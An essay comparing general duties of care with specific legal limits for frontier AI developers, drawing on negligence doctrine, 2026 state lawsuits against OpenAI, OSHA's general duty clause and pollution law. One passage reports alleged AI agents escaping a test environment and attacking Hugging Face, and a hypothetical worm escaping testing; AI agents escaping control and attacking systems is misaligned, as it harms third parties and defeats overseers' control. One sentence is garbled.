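# From a General Duty of Care to Specific, Enforceable Limits for Advanced AI Developers

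## What a duty of care requires, and how a specific limit differs

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Drivers, doctors and manufacturers owe one, and so do companies that build artificial intelligence. The duty does not specify what those steps are. A judge, jury or regulator decides later what was reasonable, usually after something has gone wrong, by looking at what the defendant knew and could have done.

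A general duty states a goal or a degree of care, such as "drive with reasonable care." A specific limit, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour," is a rule that a legislature or agency sets in advance, precisely enough that an inspector can check whether a company has met it. Traffic law usually contains both, since a driver can be under the speed limit and still be careless, for example by driving at 40 miles per hour in fog.

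The difference now matters in practice for frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says what the company will do if it finds one. A 2024 California bill would have required these companies to take "reasonable care", while later laws and bills require them to write a framework and follow it. Neither requirement specifies how safe a model has to be. Someone still has to decide that, and the effect of either rule depends heavily on who decides, when they decide, and what they must prove before they can act.

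### Negligence and the Hand formula

In the United States and other common-law countries, the duty of care belongs mainly to negligence, a branch of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that frontier developers already owe this duty without any new statute, because everyone owes it to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. To win, a claimant must establish four elements with evidence that makes the claim more likely true than false.

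1. **Duty.** The defendant owed this claimant a duty of care. Courts define the duty broadly, with exceptions. They often find no duty to stop a third party from committing a crime, and only a narrow one to prevent purely financial loss or emotional distress.
2. **Breach.** The defendant took less than reasonable care.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the careless act, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
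4. **Damage.** Someone suffered a real injury, normally to body or property.

The last element, harm, matters more for AI than it might seem. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can issue a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. If a developer releases a dangerous model that happens to harm nobody, it can't be sued for negligence either, and it faces no penalty unless some other law applies.

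In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical cases, researchers testing a new model prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and does a lot of damage. The owners of those machines were foreseeably at risk, they suffered property damage, and investigators can perhaps trace the worm to its source. The remaining dispute, as would usually be the case, is about breach, or whether the containment was good enough.

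The best-known test for breach comes from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if

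B < P × L,

that is, if the precaution costs less than the loss one should expect without it. Strictly, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, since few precautions remove a risk entirely. Courts seldom do the sum. Jurors normally hear only that they should ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, but the considerations are much the same: how foreseeable the risk was, how grave, and how burdensome the safeguard.

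A company cannot avoid this analysis just by showing that it did what its competitors do. Hand had already rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings, and hardly any tug owner supplied one at the time. Hand still found the tugs unfit for the voyage, reasoning that an entire industry can be slow to adopt an available device and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it does not settle the question. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as a strong sign of negligence, but they give compliance less weight as a defence.

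To apply the formula, suppose a safeguard such as a better-isolated test environment would cost a developer $20 million and eliminate the risk of the model causing a $1 billion loss. Experts who have examined the model put the probability of that loss without the safeguard at anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Leaving out the $20 million safeguard is |
|---|---|---|
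| 0.1% | $1 million | reasonable |
| 1% | $10 million | reasonable |
| 2% | $20 million | the break-even point |
| 5% | $50 million | careless |
| 10% | $100 million | careless |

The expected loss ranges from one-twentieth of the safeguard's cost to five times its cost, so people who agree on the cost, the damage and the legal test can still reach opposite verdicts. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much, because the verdict depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which would make the developer careless, while the geometric mean is 1%, which would not.

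This problem is manageable for road accidents because insurers have counted millions of them. No comparable record exists for an AI model that escapes its test environment or helps somebody build a weapon. Jurors would also consider the question after the accident, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

With a specific limit, a court does not have to estimate P. If a regulator had required the isolated environment for every model above some level of hacking ability, the only question afterwards would be whether the developer had one. The requirement would also matter in a negligence suit. Choi explains that breaking a well-defined safety requirement can itself prove that the defendant was unreasonable, a doctrine called negligence per se. But P is still uncertain, and the regulator has to estimate it earlier than a court would, with less information,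 and for every company at once.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a specific limit a "rule" and a general duty a "standard". Standards in this sense are different from technical standards, the detailed documents in which expert bodies set out how to do or measure something.

The classic analysis is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow. He argues that the essential difference is when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while adjudicators give a standard its content afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, because somebody has to investigate the activity and set the limit. A standard takes more work to apply, because each court has to do that investigation for the case in front of it, and everyone who wants to obey the law has to predict what a court will conclude. Rules therefore suit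 conduct that recurs often in similar form, where one investigation serves thousands of cases, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied, where much of the work of writing a rule would be wasted.

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) breaks precision into three parts. A good rule uses words with a settled meaning, is easy to apply to actual situations, and produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted. These qualities conflict, as Diver shows with rules for retiring airline pilots. "Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday" is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets sick ones of 58 fly. "Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" covers exactly the right people, but nobody can tell in advance who they are. A long medical formula might be more accurate than both, but slow and expensive to use. Many proposed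 limits for AI resemble the age rule. Training compute, for instance, is easy to count but only loosely related to danger.

Invented figures can illustrate Kaplow's trade-off. Suppose a specific limit costs $10 million to write and $50,000 to apply in each case, while a general duty costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply, mostly for lawyers and expert witnesses. The limit costs $9 million more at the start and saves $450,000 per case, so it pays for itself after 20 cases. A country with thousands of similar factories reaches 20 cases quickly. With a handful of frontier developers and perhaps two major lawsuits in a decade, the general duty looks far cheaper, at $2 million in total compared with $10.1 million for the limit.

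There are two reasons to distrust that answer. The first is that it counts lawsuits, but a developer has to work out what the law requires each time it trains or releases a model, whether or not anyone sues. Suppose five developers each make ten such decisions a year, and that working out the law costs a tenth of what it would in a lawsuit. The limit then saves $45,000 per decision and breaks even after 200 decisions, or four years. AI changes quickly, so a limit written for one generation of models might need rewriting before it had paid for itself.

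The other, more important reason is that the calculation leaves out the harm. With a possible loss of $1 billion, a change of one percentage point in its probability is worth $10 million, which is more than the $8.1 million gap between the two forms in the two-lawsuit case. A clear limit is therefore the better choice if it makes companies careful enough to lower the risk by a point, but it is worse by an even larger margin if it is badly aimed and raises the risk by a point because companies spend their effort on the wrong safeguard. When possible losses are in the hundreds of billions, the cost of lawyers and rule-writers is very small by comparison.

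Rare disasters make both a general duty and a specific limit difficult to apply, because there is little experience to learn from. Rule-writers have to choose a number before anybody knows much. Courts applying a general duty can wait and learn, which is a great advantage in ordinary life, where people gradually learn what reasonable care means from a steady run of small accidents. When accidents are few and enormous, the first may do more harm than the law was supposed to prevent. A 2024 proposal for frontier AI tries to address this problem by starting with broad principles and tightening them into rules as knowledge builds up.

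### The dispute over negligence for AI

Scholars disagree about whether negligence law suits AI. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends it most thoroughly in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he treats the vagueness of the duty as an advantage for this technology. A single model can write software, give medical advice and carry out long tasks on its own, while narrower bodies of law tend to fit only one of those roles. Product liability, for example, deals with things that companies sell, so it may not apply when a model does damage inside the company before release, or when poor security lets thieves copy one. The duty to take reasonable care applies in both cases.

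Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence lets courts weigh benefits to outsiders. A model that finds flaws in software helps people who repair them as well as people who exploit them. The developer collects only part of the benefit, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a tool that would have done more good than harm.

The defence makes substantial concessions. If a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may recover nothing under existing doctrine, because the loss is purely financial and the developer had no duty to prevent it. Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty to cover AI agents that do things which would be torts or crimes if a person did them. Breach is also hard to prove, because it can be expensive to establish what happened inside the company. When the model has behaved in a clearly flawed way, Ramakrishnan would let a jury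 infer carelessness from the malfunction alone.

The last concession seems to me-free reading the most damaging.

Liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. In the worked example, a company whose own study arrives at 5% has produced the best evidence against itself, which it could have avoided by never running the study. Since the public depends heavily on these companies to discover what their models can do, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

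Another weakness of the reasonableness test, Choi argues, is that it depends on broad agreement about good practice and works poorly where practitioners are divided. Software is a discouraging precedent, since decades of effort have produced no agreed account of "reasonable" software development. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that judges without technical training would be making decisions that shape a whole industry before the technology or the norms around it have settled.

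Choi suggests keeping negligence but using the version that courts apply to doctors, who escape liability if they followed a recognised school of practice, even one that most colleagues reject. For AI, this would largely undo *The T.J. Hooper*. It would also give a few companies considerable influence over their own legal obligations, because in such a small industry the custom is whatever those companies do. Choi responds that experts would have to testify in open court about the custom, and that plainly unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

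The objection is strongest in cases like the worked example, where competent people's estimates of the probability differ by a factor of 100. It is much weaker where a developer did something that no school of thought would defend, such as leaving a model known to be good at hacking unmonitored for days.

Strict liability avoids the argument about reasonableness because it does not require proof of breach. Whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to lengthen the list. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, sets out a model bill that would add frontier AI. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and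 capable of causing catastrophic harm. Developers would be liable if such a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. They could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The Institute's main argument for strict liability is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence.

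In the worked example, strict liability would leave the company, rather than the jury, to estimate P. A developer that expects to pay the full $1 billion if the harm occurs will buy the $20 million safeguard if it estimates P at above 2%, and no court has to decide whose estimate was right. This is attractive if developers know more than anyone else about their models. But Choi notes that if they do not know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost, strict liability penalizes them without helping them learn anything.

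It also fails for the largest losses, as negligence does. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law cannot give it a sufficient financial reason to prevent losses larger than its own worth. Investors recently valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). A $1 billion loss is well within that value, but a pandemic costing $10 trillion would exceed it more than tenfold, and a company that considered only what it could lose itself would ignore most of the damage.

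### General duties in court in 2026

Courts have so far had little chance to decide what reasonable care means for a general-purpose model. One of the first prominent cases concerned Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued it and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal judge let the claim proceed. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her suit and four related ones. Most tort claims settle, so courts can go years without ruling on what reasonable care requires.

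At least eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, mostly under old and very general laws. Consumer protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as safety. Both suit attorneys general better than negligence does, because a state can ask for penalties or a court order without identifying an individual victim and proving that person's loss.

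Florida sued first, on June 1, and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, as well as deceptive practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicides and assisted mass shooters. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). In the latest reported step, on September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). If the judge granted it, a single state court would decide what safeguards a frontier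 developer needs before it may train a model.

Eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents. Texas filed its own consumer protection suit later that month, as reported in Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

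California's suit, filed on November 16, comes closest to the catastrophic risks that frontier AI bills address. It concerns an incident in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state alleges that the company had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed earlier signs of escape. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The incident closely resembles the escaped worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined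 in 2024, which should make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

The state's nuisance claim would require a court to judge whether OpenAI's testing was unreasonably dangerous, which again means weighing costs and probabilities. The deception claim is simpler to prove. OpenAI told the public that it tested models under strict control, and the state alleges that it broke its own internal policies. A court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did, without deciding how much control would have been enough. But a company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less.

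OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. As a defence to negligence, this argument would conflict with *The T.J. Hooper*. In private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company has contested the elements more directly. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports its argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a product. If that second argument succeeds, it would rule out product liability claims and leave claimants more dependent on negligence.

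At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic under its power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the Hand formula, except that the FTC can act on a likely injury before anyone has suffered it. In mid-October the FTC sent each company a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. An agency spokesperson confirmed that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. The demands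 for testimony are the latest step to become public, and they seek evidence without bringing a formal charge.

Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. FTC investigations often end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts detailed obligations, commonly for twenty years. Such an order turns a general ban on unfair practices into specific requirements for that company. These requirements are negotiated in private and do not bind its competitors.

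## The general duty clause in American workplace safety law

American workplace safety law has combined a general duty with specific limits for more than fifty years. Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, known as the general duty clause, requires employers to provide a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring workers or are "likely to" do so. Section 5(a)(2) requires employers to "comply with occupational safety and health standards" that the Secretary of Labor has issued. A standard in this Act is usually a specific limit, such as a maximum concentration of a chemical in the air, which is nearly the opposite of what Kaplow means by the word.

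The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, enforces both. Its inspectors issue citations, each with a proposed penalty and a deadline for fixing the problem. An employer can contest a citation before an administrative law judge, then ask for review by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a separate three-member body, and finally go to a federal appeals court.

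When OSHA cites an employer for breaking a standard, it has to show that the standard applied, that the employer did not follow it, that workers were exposed, and that the employer knew or should have known. It does not normally have to prove that the condition was dangerous, because it addressed that question when it wrote the standard. Under the general duty clause, OSHA has to prove the danger in every case.

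### What OSHA has to prove

The modern reading of the clause comes from *National Realty & Construction Co. v. OSHRC* (1973). A foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when it tipped over and killed him. OSHA cited the company even though it had a policy against such rides.

The word "free" in the statute is unqualified. Miller argues in *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 and the Law of Torts* that courts therefore cannot balance cost against risk as they do in negligence cases, because Congress already did so when it chose which hazards employers had to remove. Read literally, the clause would force an employer that could not remove a hazard to close or keep paying penalties. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read the duty less strictly. He held that a workplace could not be merely "reasonably free" of a hazard,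 but that the duty had to be "an achievable one", so it covered only hazards that employers could prevent, as determined by the informed judgment of safety experts. OSHA lost the case because it had not shown what the company should have done differently to keep people off the loader.

Courts and the Commission have since settled on four elements. OSHA must prove that a condition or activity at the workplace presented a hazard, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard, that it was causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and that a feasible means existed to eliminate or materially reduce it.

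Each element has its own case law. A hazard means a significant risk of harm, more than a bare possibility. It is recognised if the employer or its industry knows of it, and the industry's knowledge is often recorded in a technical standard. Russell and Surma, in *OSH Law Primer, Part IV*, add that OSHA can also rely on common sense to show recognition, though its policy reserves this for flagrant or obvious cases. A hazard usually meets the "likely" requirement if death or serious harm would be the likely result of an accident, even if the accident itself was unlikely. A remedy is feasible if it is technically and economically possible. If the employer already has a safety programme, OSHA must also show that the programme is inadequate.

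The clause is stricter than negligence in that OSHA can cite an employer before anybody is hurt, and workers' consent to a risk is no defence. It is also narrower, because an employer has no duty under it to remove a hazard that nobody in the industry has recognised, however deadly. The D.C. Circuit now requires OSHA to prove that a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have taken the precaution in the citation, which is close to what a jury decides in a negligence case.

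### SeaWorld and the killer whales

In February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum seized the trainer Dawn Brancheau during a show at SeaWorld Orlando and pulled her into the pool, where she drowned. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and proposed a $70,000 penalty. The remedies included physical barriers between trainers and whales. The D.C. Circuit upheld the citation two to one in *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014).

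SeaWorld disputed that the hazard was recognized and that there was a feasible way to reduce it, and OSHA proved both largely from the company's own conduct. Tilikum had killed a trainer at a Canadian park in 1991. SeaWorld did not let trainers swim with him and made guests stay five feet behind the pool walls. Its incident reports described whales biting trainers and lunging at them, and in 2006 a whale repeatedly held a trainer underwater over about ten minutes. SeaWorld replied that it controlled the risk by training the whales and by teaching staff to spot signs of aggression. But in several of the reported attacks, including the one that killed Brancheau, staff saw no immediate warning signs.

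Feasibility was even easier to establish. After the death, SeaWorld had stopped all swimming with its whales and kept trainers at a distance from Tilikum, so it could not plausibly argue that doing so was impossible. It never argued that the changes hurt its profits.

This way of proving a case turned SeaWorld's record-keeping and its improvements after the accident, both of which a safety regulator would want, into the evidence against it. An employer that had recorded less and changed nothing would have been harder to cite, although three earlier deaths involving killer whales would have partly supported OSHA's case.

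The duty's generality also reduced the punishment. OSHA had called the violation wilful, but the administrative law judge downgraded it to "serious" and cut the penalty to $7,000, observing that no specific standard existed and that OSHA had not shown that SeaWorld knew it was breaking the law.

Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, dissented. He pointed out that football, stock-car racing and bull riding are also dangerous and that people choose to take part in them knowing the risk, and he asked who decides that the risk is too high. The majority answered that Congress had decided when it put the duty on employers without exempting entertainment. The majority declined to rule on football because OSHA had not tried to regulate it.

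### A death from heat

OSHA lost a case over a more ordinary hazard, heat. On August 1, 2012, a 60-year-old temporary worker started his first day with A.H. Sturgill Roofing, which was replacing the flat roof of a bank in Ohio. The temperature was about 72°F when he began at 6:30 a.m. and about 82°F when he collapsed at 11:40. At the hospital his core body temperature was 105.4°F, and he died three weeks later of complications from heat stroke. OSHA cited the company for two violations and proposed penalties totaling $8,820. An administrative law judge affirmed both citations, but in February 2019 the Commission reversed the judge by two votes to one in *Secretary of Labor v. A.H. Sturgill Roofing, Inc.*

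OSHA had to prove that the roof was dangerously hot, but no rule defined how much heat was dangerous. It relied on a National Weather Service chart that combines temperature and humidity into a heat index with four warning levels: caution, extreme caution, danger and extreme danger. The index that morning peaked at 85°F, within the lowest level. But the index is meant for shade, and full sun can raise it by up to 15°F. The people involved in the case disagreed about how much to add for conditions on the roof.

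| Whose estimate | Adjustment for sun or the roof | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Commission majority | none, for lack of evidence | caution |
| OSHA's medical expert | 7.5°F added to the index | extreme caution |
| The foreman, followed by the dissent | 10°F, because the roof felt that much hotter than the ground | extreme caution |
| Administrative law judge | 15°F, added to the temperature before working out the index | danger |

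The majority held that the expert had not explained the 7.5°F figure and that the judge had misread the chart. It also doubted that the chart applied. The chart's warnings are for "prolonged exposure or strenuous activity", but OSHA had offered no evidence of how long exposure must last to be "prolonged", and witnesses described the work as moderate at most. Nor would the majority treat the death as proof of a hazard. The man had congestive heart failure, which Sturgill did not know about and, in the majority's view, could not lawfully have asked about.

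OSHA also failed to prove a feasible remedy. It had proposed five measures, including scheduled rest and a plan for getting new workers used to the heat. The majority read these as alternatives, so Sturgill needed to have adopted only one of them. The company gave new workers the lightest tasks and let everyone take water, shade and breaks as they wished. OSHA never specified how much less time the man should have spent on the roof.

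Commissioner Attwood, dissenting, thought it made no sense to treat the measures as alternatives, because a worker who drinks plenty of water still needs time to get used to the heat. That seems physiologically right, but it doesn't supply the missing number. Chairman MacDougall, concurring, criticised "excessive heat" as a "moving target" that gave employers no fair notice of what to do.

OSHA also failed to prove the second violation, which concerned one of its own standards. A regulation can be as general as the statute behind it, and this one requires construction employers to instruct workers in avoiding unsafe conditions without specifying what they must teach. The Commission therefore asked what a reasonably prudent employer would have taught, and found that OSHA had not proved this.

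*Sturgill* did not end heat enforcement. According to experts cited in Business Insurance's *OSHA use of general duty clause in citations troubles commissioners*, the decision depended on very specific facts and left OSHA free to bring other heat cases. Such cases are still hard to win. In one, reported in Safety News Alert's *Judge throws out OSHA fine in heat-related death*, a worker for Aldridge Electric died of heat stroke on a Chicago highway project in 2013. Another administrative law judge threw out the fine because OSHA had not shown that a hazard existed or that the employer should have known of one.

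### The unfinished heat rule

A specific limit would have avoided much of this argument. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the government's research body for workplace safety, recommended a heat standard in 1972. OSHA formally began work on one in 2021 and published a proposal in August 2024. The proposal would require employers to take protective measures at a heat index of 80°F and add more at 90°F (Garza 2026, *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can*).

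Every estimate in the *Sturgill* table is above 80°F, so OSHA would not have needed to prove which was correct. The proposal also includes the kind of number that OSHA could not supply in that case. One option limits new workers' time in the heat on their first day to 20% of a normal shift, or 96 minutes out of eight hours, which an inspector could check with a watch. It is less clear whether that limit would have saved the roofer. OSHA's expert testified that only a full prevention programme probably would have.

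Even a numerical trigger leaves room for dispute. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026) suggests that an employer's choice of measure may matter more than the regulation. The main alternative to the heat index is the wet bulb globe temperature, which also accounts for sun and wind. The two sides in *Sturgill* disagreed about how to count the effect of the sun.

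The rule is still a proposal. OSHA finished its public hearing in July 2025 and closed the comment period that October. Its latest agenda, published in July 2026, schedules a supplemental proposal for December 2026 and final action for October 2027, according to AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026). If OSHA keeps to that schedule, it will issue the rule 55 years after the Institute's recommendation.

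Congress may block the heat rule first. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to do so, H.R. 6213, on a party-line vote. Its sponsor, Representative Mark Messmer, calls the rule "one-size-fits-all" and prefers to leave the matter to the states, though Garza points out that Texas and Florida have barred their own cities from setting heat rules. OSHA expanded its heat inspection programme in April 2026. NASP's *Nothing Is Final Yet* (2026) notes that the agency still relies on the general duty clause for heat.

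### Why specific limits come late and grow old

Heat is an extreme case, but OSHA is slow to regulate most hazards. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant health and safety standards that OSHA had issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The auditors attributed the delays to growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and unusually demanding review by the courts.

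Much of that demand comes from a Supreme Court case about benzene, a solvent and fuel ingredient that causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little direct evidence about the risk below 10. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest limit that was feasible for industry.

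The Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision. No opinion had a majority, but later courts have followed the one that four justices joined. Before OSHA lowers a limit, it must show that existing exposure more likely than not poses a significant risk, and that the new limit would reduce it. The four justices wrote that Congress was concerned "not with absolute safety, but with the elimination of significant ...". As rough markers, they said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. OSHA has used one death per thousand workers over a working lifetime as a benchmark ever since.

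The justices did not require scientific certainty, and OSHA met their test. In 1987, after workers had waited nine years, it reissued the same limit of 1 part per million, this time with a full risk assessment.

The significant-risk requirement also applies under the general duty clause, since in *Sturgill* the Commission relied on the Benzene decision. In 1986, it had thrown out a general-duty case about a carcinogen because OSHA's estimate of the risk was too speculative.

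In 1989 OSHA tried to speed up the setting of exposure limits with a single rule covering 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212 of them, set limits for another 164 that had none, and left the rest unchanged. Industry groups challenged parts of the rule as too strict, and unions challenged others as too weak. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992) a federal appeals court struck down the entire rule. The court held that OSHA could address many substances in one proceeding, but had to show a significant risk for each one and prove that each limit was feasible in the affected industries.

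The old limits therefore came back. OSHA had adopted most of them in 1971, when Congress gave it two years to turn existing federal and industry limits into law without the usual rulemaking. Many came from a list that a professional association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. OSHA has since replaced a few, such as those for silica and beryllium, but most of the 1971 limits are still in force, and the agency acknowledges that many are outdated and inadequate. The 1989 rule had reduced the carbon monoxide limit from 50 parts per million to 35, but today it is 50 again.

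The auditors found that OSHA issued about two standards a year across all types of hazards. At that pace, it would need nearly two centuries to redo the 376 new or lowered limits one at a time.

An outdated limit can be worse than no limit. Russell and Surma explain that OSHA cannot use the general duty clause where a standard specifically addresses the hazard. An employer that keeps a chemical just under its 1971 limit is therefore usually safe from citation, even if newer research supports a lower one. The D.C. Circuit recognised an exception in 1987 for employers who know that a standard does not protect their workers, but OSHA then has to prove that the employer knew.

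### The case for the clause, and the attempt to narrow it

The House committee that worked on the Act in 1970 explained that the clause would protect people in "such unique circumstances that no standard has yet been enacted". Killer whale trainers fit that description. It would not make sense for an agency to spend seven years writing a rule for so few workers, and without the clause OSHA could have done nothing about the danger to SeaWorld's other trainers.

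The general duty clause also covers some common dangers. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule* lists heat, infectious disease, ergonomic strain and workplace violence as hazards for which OSHA has no standard. Within days of *Sturgill*, the Commission upheld a general-duty citation against Integra Health Management, issued after a client stabbed an employee to death during a home visit.

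Critics object to using the clause as a substitute for rulemaking. Wright anticipated this objection in *National Realty*, where he recommended that OSHA impose very costly precautions through regulations, which industry could comment on in advance, instead of through "adventurous enforcement" of the clause. The objection is strong for heat, which is widespread and has been well understood for decades, but much weaker for hazards that are rare or new.

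In July 2025 OSHA proposed to stop using the clause against hazards that are integral to a professional or performing occupation and that the employer cannot eliminate without fundamentally altering the activity. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) adopts the reasoning of Kavanaugh's dissent. It also relies on later Supreme Court decisions requiring clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political significance.

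The Economic Policy Institute puts the number of workers affected by the change at 115,000 or more, but that figure counts everyone in the performing and sporting occupations that OSHA listed. OSHA expects the change to affect about 1% of them, plus a few hundred animal handlers, instructors, journalists and others, or roughly 1,500 people in all. It expects employers to save about $514,000 a year.

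The low estimate depends on a narrow reading that the text does not guarantee. OSHA's list of sectors is only illustrative, and the agency left the key terms undefined. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover even SeaWorld. The D.C. Circuit found that barriers and distance did not change the essential nature of the whale shows, which suggests that the exemption would not apply, but OSHA now sides with the dissenting judge. Fourteen states and the National Safety Council have asked the agency to withdraw the proposal, according to Safety+Health's *NSC joins 14 states in urging OSHA to withdraw proposed changes*. OSHA included the proposal in public hearings that began in August 2026 and had not issued a final rule by then.

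## American pollution law: from proving harm to numerical limits in permits

Congress has twice replaced a general goal in American pollution law with specific limits, for water in 1972 and for toxic air pollutants in 1990. The older laws set goals of clean rivers and safe air and left officials to work out what each polluter had to do. Under the newer laws, officials look at how far the cleaner plants in an industry have already cut their pollution and require the rest to do about as well. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which opened in December 1970, runs both programmes.

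### Goals for rivers, 1948 to 1972

The Federal Water Pollution Control Act of 1948 left water pollution mainly to the states. Federal officials could act only when pollution endangered the health or welfare of people in another state, as the EPA Alumni Association's *Water Quality* explains. Even then, they had to send the polluter two notices, hold a public hearing, give the polluter time to follow the hearing's recommendations, and get the consent of the state where the pollution began. If they reached court, they had to prove that this polluter had endangered people in another state, and the judge had to consider whether a clean-up was practical and affordable. Murray Stein, a federal enforcement official, later called the procedure "almost an Alice in Wonderland technique". The government never used it before Congress amended the Act in 1956.

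The 1956 amendments removed the polluting state's veto over lawsuits but added another step, a conference between federal and state officials. The government convened 51 of these conferences by 1971. Only three or four led to a hearing, and one led to a lawsuit, against the city of St. Joseph, Missouri. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on pollution, said in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971* (1971) that more than four years passed between the first conference and a consent decree. The city then built a treatment plant, but within two years the plant was treating only half of the city's sewage. Barry (1970), in *The Evolution of the Enforcement Provisions of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act*, summed up the Act's history as one of "delayed and inadequate response".

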